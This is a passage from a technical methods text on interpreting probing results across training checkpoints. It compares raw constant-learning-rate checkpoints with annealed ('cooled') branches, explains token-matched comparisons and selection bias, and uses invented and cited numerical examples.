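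If the researcher has several trunks, each trunk's average difference between the two checkpoints counts as one observation. Four trunks with eight branches per checkpoint have 64 branches in total, but they provide only four observations for a claim about networks in general. The extra branches make each observation more precise, but they can't show how a fifth trunk would behave.

### Cooling only the ends and the turning points

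One can save compute by probing all the raw checkpoints and cooling only the earliest, the latest and those where the raw curve appears to turn. At $0.02N$ steps per branch, four branches from each of four checkpoints add 32% to the original training steps, compared with 80% for ten checkpoints. The repeats are then concentrated at the checkpoints most useful for checking whether a rise or fall in the raw curve remains after the cooldown.

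Chance partly determines which checkpoints look like turning points. Suppose 20 raw checkpoints all have a true score of 80, and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest measured score will be about 81.9 on average. If a researcher anneals that checkpoint and annealing has no effect, the new score will average 80, because it has a new error. The peak will seem to have lost 1.9 points, and the researcher could easily conclude that the learning rate caused the drop.

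New test sentences don't fully remove this bias, because the noise in a saved checkpoint's weights is the same for every sentence. A better remedy is to look for turning points among only the odd-numbered raw checkpoints, then take the raw score from their even-numbered neighbours and start the cooldowns there. The checkpoints need to be far enough apart that most of the noise in their weights differs.

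Selective cooling can also miss a change. If a property fades while the falling learning rate makes the remaining information easier to decode, the raw curve may stay flat, and nobody will cool a checkpoint from the middle of it. The researcher can reduce this risk by choosing two or three extra checkpoints at random before looking at the raw curve, and cooling those too. If their cooled scores clearly depart from the pattern at the checkpoints selected from the curve, the study needs more branches.

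### Averaging checkpoints instead

Averaging the weights of several trunk checkpoints needs no extra training, but it doesn't produce the same network as a cooldown. Tian and colleagues recommend it for estimating how well a model would perform after annealing without launching a series of decay runs, because averaged and annealed models had such close benchmark scores. Over a span of 80 billion tokens, averaging four checkpoints raised their mean benchmark score from 60.3 to 63.4, and averaging 16 raised it only to 63.6. But the averaged network had a loss of 0.697, compared with 0.675 for a decayed one, and its weight matrices had different singular values. Averaging is therefore useful for reducing noise when looking for turning points on a constant-rate trunk, but claims about cooled networks still need real cooldowns.

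## Reading the raw and cooled curves together

A cooled copy has trained on more tokens than the checkpoint it came from. So to measure the effect of the falling learning rate, a researcher has to compare the copy with the trunk checkpoint that has processed the same number of tokens.

### Matching the token counts

Let $R(t)$ be the probe's score on the trunk at step $t$, and let $C(t,T)$ be its score on a branch that leaves the trunk at step $t$ and cools for $T$ steps. The difference between the cooled copy and its starting checkpoint has two parts:

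$$C(t,T)-R(t) = \underbrace{R(t+T)-R(t)}_{\text{more training}} + \underbrace{C(t,T)-R(t+T)}_{\text{annealing effect}}.$$

This works if the trunk's learning rate is constant and the branch trains on the same batches as the trunk. With a cosine trunk, the score at $t+T$ has to come from an extra branch trained at a constant rate.

On a graph, the cooled score therefore belongs at step $t+T$. If the researcher plots it at $t$, its distance from the raw curve includes the effects of both annealing and extra training.

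The trunk's score at $t+T$ enters both parts with opposite signs. If chance makes it one point too high, the gain attributed to training is one point too high and the gain attributed to annealing is one point too low. A trunk checkpoint that scores too high by chance can therefore make it look as if the model improved quickly and the cooldown then undid the improvement. Repeating the constant-rate stretch with the text in a different order reduces this error.

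The annealing effect also includes lost progress. In the river-valley account, a branch with a linear cooldown travels only half as far as the trunk. If the trunk gains 4 points over $T$ steps, the branch might gain only 2, leaving it 2 points behind before any benefit from settling. Also comparing the branch with the trunk at step $t+T/2$ gives a rough estimate of the effect of settling alone. For a $1-\sqrt{x}$ cooldown, the corresponding step is $t+T/3$. The estimate is rough because it relies on a simple model and because that trunk checkpoint has processed less text than the branch.

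### Two explanations of a final fall

Suppose, in an invented example, that a trunk trains at a constant rate for 80,000 steps and then decays to zero over the next 20,000. A probe's accuracy rises to 85% and drops to 81% after the decay. The researcher goes back and cools copies from steps 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000, with the same length and shape as the final decay. The table shows two possible outcomes:

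| Step | Trunk at constant rate | Cooled, case A | Cooled, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80 | | |
| 40,000 | 84 | 80 | 84 |
| 60,000 | 85 | 81 | 85 |
| 80,000 | 85 | 81 | 85 |
| 100,000 | not trained | 81 | 81 |

In case A, the annealing effect is −4 at all three earlier points. The cooled curve is almost flat, so annealing caused the final fall, and the network did not lose the property late in training. Lost progress can't explain this, because the trunk gains nothing between steps 60,000 and 80,000, yet the branch covering those steps still ends 4 points lower.

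In case B, three similar cooldowns did no harm, so annealing alone does not explain the final fall. The training text may have changed in the last 20,000 steps, or networks that have trained for longer may react differently to a cooldown. The researcher can continue the trunk to step 100,000 at its constant learning rate. A score of 81 there would point to the text or the extra training, while 85 would mean the last cooldown did the damage. In that case, repeating the cooldown branch would show whether the fall was an accident.

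Plotting the cooled scores at the branches' starting points would distort both cases. In case A, the gaps would be 0, −3 and −4, making annealing look increasingly harmful. In case B, they would be +4, +1 and 0, as if annealing had helped at first and then stopped helping. Both trends come entirely from the trunk's early rise.

A real measurement with the shape of case A comes from work on fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues (2025) had observed that models forget more during fine-tuning if their pretraining lasted longer, and they suggested that the additional tokens made the models more sensitive. Rofin and colleagues suspected the learning rate. They estimated the sharpness of saved checkpoints by adding small random changes $\epsilon$ to the weights $\theta$ and measuring how far the predictions moved:

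$$\text{estimated sharpness} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta+\epsilon}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\right],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In both models with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, SmolLM3 and Apertus-8B, the estimate stayed flat through the stable stretch and surged once the rate fell.

If more tokens had been the main cause, sharpness should have risen during the stable stretch too. But each model has only one decay, at the end, so its late timing could still matter. Cooling earlier checkpoints would test whether it does. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues cooled earlier checkpoints to study quantization error, which also depends on sharpness, and found similar errors in all the cooled copies, however long the trunk had trained.

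### Both curves fall

If the trunk's learning rate is constant and every branch has the same cooldown, a fall in both curves is good evidence that longer training makes the property harder for this kind of probe to decode. A change in learning rate can't have caused the fall in the raw curve, and noise from a high learning rate is unlikely to explain the fall in the cooled curve.

The network may still contain the information in a form or place that the probe misses. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out that a network's nonlinear layers can produce final activations with poor linear structure even when the network classifies its training examples accurately. Fitting a small nonlinear probe to both the raw and cooled networks can test for this. If its score holds steady while the linear probe's falls, the network still encodes the property but in a different form.

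The property may also have moved to another layer. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies networks whose training data stops including some rules of an artificial grammar. To allow for such a move, it fits a probe at the input embedding and after every layer, then reports the highest test accuracy. This suits a claim that information is gone, because finding the information in any layer refutes the claim. The researcher should still choose the layer using validation sentences rather than test sentences.

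In that study, the probes are trained only on sequences that follow the remaining rules, while the test sequences follow a deleted rule. A low score can therefore mean either that the network has lost the information or that it now represents the deleted rules differently from the others. Fitting a second probe with examples of the deleted rules would distinguish the two. The same applies to a probe for tense that is trained on common verbs and tested on rare ones.

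If selectivity rises while accuracy falls, as it did for lemmas in OLMo-2-7B, the property may still be as well organised as before. A cooled curve would show whether that pattern persists when the learning rates match.

### Only the cooled curve rises

Here the trunk seems to have stopped learning the property, but copies cooled from later checkpoints represent it better. On the noise-floor account, the trunk is still improving, but noise from its high learning rate keeps the probe from detecting the improvement.

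People make this mistake with the training loss too. *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a stretch from about step 20,000 to step 68,461 in which the loss barely moved. An observer took the plateau for a stall, although most of the remaining improvement was due to come in the decay. The report recommends reading such a plateau as normal. But a single decay at the end doesn't prove that the plateau was useful. Testing that would require a second decay, branched from step 20,000. If it reached the same final loss, the 48,000 steps in between would have achieved little.

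*No Second Run* (2026) reports a similar case, with fine-tuning in place of a cooldown. Over one stretch of pretraining, the models' average benchmark score fell from 61.41 to 60.76, while their score after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. The changes are small, and the case is only an analogy because fine-tuning teaches new skills on new data. Still, it shows that a checkpoint's score as saved and its score after a standard treatment can move in opposite directions.

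The analogy also suggests a rival explanation, that later checkpoints may hold no more information than earlier ones but learn more during the cooldown. A flat trunk curve rules out a benefit from the extra text at the high learning rate, but a low rate may let the network learn from that text in ways it couldn't at the high one.

Averaging the weights of neighbouring trunk checkpoints removes noise without further training, so it can help check whether the trunk learned a property before cooling. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) reports that averaged checkpoints closely track the validation performance of a run whose learning rate falls faster. If a probe's score on averaged checkpoints also rises along the trunk, the trunk had already learned the property. If the score stays flat, the question remains open, because averaging and cooling produce somewhat different networks.

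The probe may also be doing some of the work. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, probes extracted the correct answers to all eight tasks at checkpoints where the networks could not yet produce them. The paper cautions that a probe has its own capacity to learn the mapping from activations to answers. Cleaner activations could make any set of labels easier to learn, including random ones. Take these invented accuracies:

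| | Trunk | Cooled copy | Annealing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Random labels | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| Selectivity | 50 | 48 | −2 |

The cooldown raised probe accuracy by 4 points on the property and by 6 points on arbitrary labels. The 4-point gain is therefore no evidence that the cooldown helped this property in particular.

### The gap widens

If the gap between the token-matched curves grows, the same cooldown is changing the score more at later checkpoints. The trunk's noise may be hiding more of what the network has learned, or later networks may contain features that need a low learning rate to form properly.

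Before accepting either explanation, the researcher should check whether accuracy is a suitable scale. In the earlier example of tense and synonyms, a linear probe's accuracy was $\Phi(\Delta/2s)$, with $\Delta$ the distance between the class averages and $s$ the scatter. Suppose every cooldown reduces the scatter by exactly 20% and leaves the distance alone:

| $\Delta/2s$ on the trunk | Accuracy, trunk | Accuracy, cooled | Gap |
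|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 73.4% | 4.3 points |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 89.4% | 5.3 points |
| 2.0 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 points |

As the network learns to separate the classes, the gap between raw and cooled accuracy first widens and then narrows, even though every cooldown changes the activations in the same way. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to each accuracy corrects for this, and the cooled value is then 1.25 times the trunk's in every row. This conversion relies on the normal distribution, so a continuous score, such as the probe's loss on the test examples, is a useful check on the trend.

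Selectivity has the same problem. Once accuracy on the real labels is near 100%, it can hardly change, so any change in selectivity comes mostly from accuracy on the random labels. The researcher should publish both accuracies as well as their difference.

A gap can also widen because later checkpoints are trained or cooled differently. Proportional cooldowns get longer as the run goes on, and the trunk may switch to different text or larger batches. Recooling an early and a late checkpoint for the same number of steps on the same text tests for these causes. The noise-floor model predicts that the gap will shrink on a cosine trunk, so a widening gap would be more surprising there than on a constant-rate trunk.

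### The curves cross

When the curves cross, annealing seems to help at one stage of training and hurt at another. A plotting error alone can produce this pattern. Suppose annealing has no effect and a trunk scores 80, 84, 85, 83 and 80 at equal intervals. Branches that run for one interval from the first four checkpoints will then score 84, 85, 83 and 80. These scores lie exactly on the raw curve when plotted at the branches' endpoints, but if the researcher plots them at the starting points, the first two lie 4 points and 1 point above the curve and the last two lie 2 and 3 points below it.

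Even correctly matched curves can cross if the trunk learns fast at first. An early branch misses much of that progress and ends below the trunk, while a late branch misses very little and ends above it because of the benefit of settling. If the early branch beats the trunk checkpoint with the same summed learning rate, the cooldown may have helped all along. If a late branch falls below the trunk, it helps to probe during the cooldown, since some cooldowns raise a score and then erase the gain.

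At the crossing point, the average annealing effect is zero, but individual predictions may have changed. On 1,000 test words, a cooldown might correct 40 errors and introduce 40 new ones. Saving each word's prediction with an identifier makes these changes visible.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows why the identifiers matter. It counted questions that Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly but for which a probe found the right candidate among six. The group in which the model gave that candidate less than an even share of the probability grew from 64 to 147 questions over training, while the group in which it gave at least an even share grew from 11 to 78. The saved records had no identifiers, so nobody can tell whether particular questions moved from one group to another. The study also chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, which may also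 have affected the counts.

If the raw and cooled curves cross for accuracy but not for selectivity, part of the reversal comes from how easily the probe learns arbitrary labels. If they cross for both, and repeated branches agree, the effect of annealing on this property probably depends on the stage of training.

### Five branches of an image generator

Hu and colleagues published scores that allow a token-matched comparison at five points. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They kept the learning rate constant at 10⁻⁴ on the trunk and lowered it to 10⁻⁶ over 40,000 steps on each branch, following a cosine schedule. They scored the images with FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

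They evaluated both the network's current weights and a running average of them, which gives each new step a weight of 0.0001 and thus covers roughly the last 10,000 steps. The effects below are the cooled score minus the trunk's at the same final step, calculated before rounding:

| Branch | Trunk | Cooled | Effect | Averaged trunk | Averaged and cooled | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280,000 to 320,000 | 13.73 | 9.71 | −4.02 | 9.50 | 9.36 | −0.13 |
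| 300,000 to 340,000 | 13.82 | 9.52 | −4.30 | 9.42 | 9.23 | −0.19 |
| 320,000 to 360,000 | 11.58 | 9.61 | −1.97 | 9.27 | 9.32 | +0.05 |
| 340,000 to 380,000 | 11.08 | 9.57 | −1.51 | 9.23 | 9.18 | −0.05 |
| 360,000 to 400,000 | 11.15 | 9.49 | −1.66 | 9.21 | 9.12 | −0.09 |

Without averaging, the trunk appears to improve from 13.73 to 11.15 late in training, mostly between steps 340,000 and 360,000. The cooled scores improve by only 0.23 over the whole period and get slightly worse between those steps, which suggests that most of the sudden improvement in the raw curve came from noise in the saved weights. Someone who saw only the raw curve might well have looked for a new ability that emerged around step 350,000.

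With averaging, the effects are much smaller, and one has the opposite sign. Averaging had already removed most of the noise that a cooldown could remove. Across 20 consecutive checkpoints after step 400,000, the total variance of the averaged weights was 0.08% of the trunk's, compared with 0.01% for a cooled network without averaging. So little noise remained that the progress lost at low learning rates could plausibly outweigh the benefit of removing it.

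The branch from step 320,000 also shows how comparing networks at different token counts can mislead. The averaged trunk scored 9.50 at that step and the averaged, cooled network scored 9.32, an apparent improvement of 0.18. But the trunk alone improved by 0.23 over the same 40,000 steps, so at matched token counts annealing made the score 0.05 worse.

The single reversal is weak evidence that the timing of the decay matters, because each starting point had only one branch. The evidence that the effect depends on the measure is stronger. Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, and sFID, a version of FID that is more sensitive to the layout of an image, were both worse for the averaged and cooled network at all five points. A probing study could have the same problem if annealing raised accuracy and lowered the margin, so the researcher should choose the main score before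 comparing the curves.

Other experiments disagree about whether averaging adds to the benefit of cooling. In the diffusion model, averaging improved the FID of every cooled network. Tian and colleagues averaged checkpoints within each of four decay runs of a language model, started between 4 and 10 trillion tokens, and found no improvement. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* reports that averaging helps less when the learning rate falls to zero. Hu and colleagues stopped the decay at a hundredth of the peak learning rate, which may account for some of the difference. A study that averages the cooled networks should also average the trunk checkpoints over the same number of steps, or the measured annealing effect will include a benefit of averaging.

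### When raw comparisons may be enough

A researcher who only wants to rank several networks may not need to cool them all. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, tested whether cooling changes the ranking. They trained language models of 100 million weights with different warmup lengths at six peak learning rates, holding the rate constant after warmup. They started branches from checkpoints at 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, decaying the learning rate linearly to zero over 5,000 steps, and 128 of these branches finished. They then ranked the warmup lengths by loss before and after the decay, separately for each peak rate and starting step.

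| Branches from step | Pairs in the same order after decay | Peak rates with the same best warmup |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 6 |
| 16,000 | 27 of 31 | 3 of 6 |
| 32,000 | 50 of 56 | 4 of 6 |
| 64,000 | 49 of 56 | 4 of 6 |
| 128,000 | 57 of 60 | 5 of 6 |

In total, 202 of 223 pairs kept their order, and the best warmup stayed the same in 22 of 30 cases. When choosing by the raw ranking gave the wrong warmup, its final loss was at most 0.0088 above the best one's, a small difference for models whose loss was above 3.

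Where the best warmup changed after the decay, the new best was longer. Topollai and Choromanska attribute this to the decay, but they compared the end of each branch with its start, so the branches had also trained for 5,000 more steps. Their main experiments show that longer warmups become more competitive with further training even at a constant learning rate, so the extra steps may explain some of the reordering. Ranking the trunks 5,000 steps after the branch point would show how much. The experiment also used only one random seed, so chance may have reversed the order of warmups with nearly equal losses.

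Rankings of optimizers are less reliable. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of up to 1.2 billion weights. They found that loss curves could cross several times while the learning rate fell, and they recommend judging optimizers only by their final checkpoints. Xu suggests this may happen because one method leads by tolerating a high learning rate, while another gains more from a late decay. The same-checkpoint comparison that Dadsetan and colleagues defend is fair, but its result applies to the learning rate at that checkpoint and may reverse after a cooldown.

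The warmup runs within each comparison shared an optimizer and a peak rate, so the decay probably affected them similarly. Raw scores are most likely to suffice when networks share an optimizer, current learning rate and step, and when the differences between their scores are much larger than the variation between repeats. Both studies ranked networks by loss, so a probing study should still cool a few pairs to check whether their order holds.

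Raw and cooled scores aren't interchangeable, even when they rank the checkpoints in the same order. In case A of the invented example, the trunk scored 84, 85 and 85, and the cooled copies scored 80, 81 and 81. The rankings are identical, but joining the final cooled score of 81 to the raw curve creates a 4-point drop that appears in neither curve.
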